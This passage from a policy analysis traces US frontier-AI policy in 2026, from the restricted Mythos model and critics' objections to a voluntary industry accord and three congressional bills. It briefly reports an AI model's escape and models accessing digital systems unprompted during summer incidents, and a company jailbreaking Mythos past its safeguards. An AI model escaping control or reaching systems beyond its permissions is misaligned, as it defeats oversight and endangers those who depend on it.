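The approaching midterm elections also explain the events of the spring poorly. A president seeking votes would not act through an unpublished letter to one company, or insist that he was not regulating anything. The elections more plausibly influenced the September accord, which Trump signed in public five weeks before election day.

### The sceptics' case

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's abilities. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and planned to charge them afterwards. When the model appeared, only a few people outside Anthropic could check the company's claims about it.

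But these warnings were easier to verify than OpenAI's had been in 2019. Anthropic described flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed. For many of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that let anyone confirm later that the company had not altered its account. Willison, an independent programmer, sided with the company on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The British tests of GPT-5.5 also suggest that such abilities were real and not just one company's marketing.

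Anthropic's self-interest showed in October, when *Politico* published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make a dangerous model harder to block. The draft fits poorly with Amodei's 10 June essay, which called for mandatory testing by outside experts and used Mythos as its main example. Anthropic's warning about Mythos could still be accurate even if the company would rather avoid strict rules.

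The demonstration was also narrow. Amodei wanted tests for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The June order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. If officials respond only to dangers that a model has already demonstrated, their rules will always trail the latest demonstration, and some dangers are much less safe to demonstrate than a flaw in a web browser.

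Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and argues that it harmed cooperation with allies without slowing the development of stronger models. The government has not published its directive of 12 June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the government acted after another company reported "jailbreaking" Mythos, or getting round its safeguards, in a way that alarmed officials. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and a security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Axios reported in June that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models at cybersecurity on two separate evaluations.

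The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that guarding access to a few models may draw money and attention away from fixing the software that makes the attacks possible. These criticisms are fair, and they matter here because political will driven by fear can produce policy that is fast but bad. By Post, Raile and Raile's definition, political will also requires committed support for a policy that decision makers agree on. Trump dropped the order after a few telephone calls, signed a shorter one twelve days later, and within a month had imposed and lifted a ban. The administration clearly saw a problem but had not settled on a solution.

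### Britain and the European Union

Mythos reopened the question in Washington of whether to test frontier models at all, but other governments had less reason to change course. Britain already had its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and received access to Mythos. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, calls it the world's best-funded body of its kind. The review that American officials discussed in May resembled one that Britain was developing, in which several government bodies check that models meet safety standards.

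The EU had binding duties for developers of the most capable models but no early access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but American export controls ended the offer within days. The EU's law did not get its officials a quick look at the model that worried them, whereas an institute with expert staff and good relations with Anthropic got one. The comparison is rough because Anthropic is American and chose whom to trust. But it suggests that a striking demonstration changes policy most in a government that has made few preparations.

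### From emergency measures to an accord

Over the summer, new events gave officials other reasons to worry, including the OpenAI model's escape that horrified participants in Engagious' focus groups. On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards. The letter cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts but does not mention Mythos (ARI, 2026).

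Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that all of these commitments were voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

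The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date breaks no law.

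The controls in the December commitments are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This wording suggests that the commitments had a different cause from the June order. In June the government was mainly worried about people using models to attack computers. By December it was also worried about models doing so unprompted, as they had in the summer's incidents. The change of course lasted at least eight months, but Mythos was no longer the only reason for it.

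### The elections and three bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view is more convincing, since a party that wins Senate seats in Kansas and Texas has usually benefited from something broader than a single new issue.

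The only AI issue on which voters could express a view directly was data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres, all but one of which went against the industry. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. This is what the backlash claim predicts, but it also supports Leicht's warning, since none of the measures concerned frontier models. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, interprets the results as a mandate for guardrails on AI. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, sponsors one of the bills that would create them.

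Voters may have affected frontier safety rules more by changing who runs Congress than through their views on frontier AI. Legislation had moved slowly before the election. In July, Trahan and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, were among the backers of the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits and incident reports from the largest developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

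By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
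| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although overriding state laws had been the main purpose of the White House framework in March. That reversal shows how far the debate had moved better than the voluntary accord does. Mythos does not fully explain the change, because limits on the pace of development respond to a fear that AI will soon do its own research, and Mythos was famous for something else.

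Any of these proposals would bind companies in a way that the June order and the accord do not, but Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, a bill supported by every Democrat would still need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with support from both parties, has one Republican backer.
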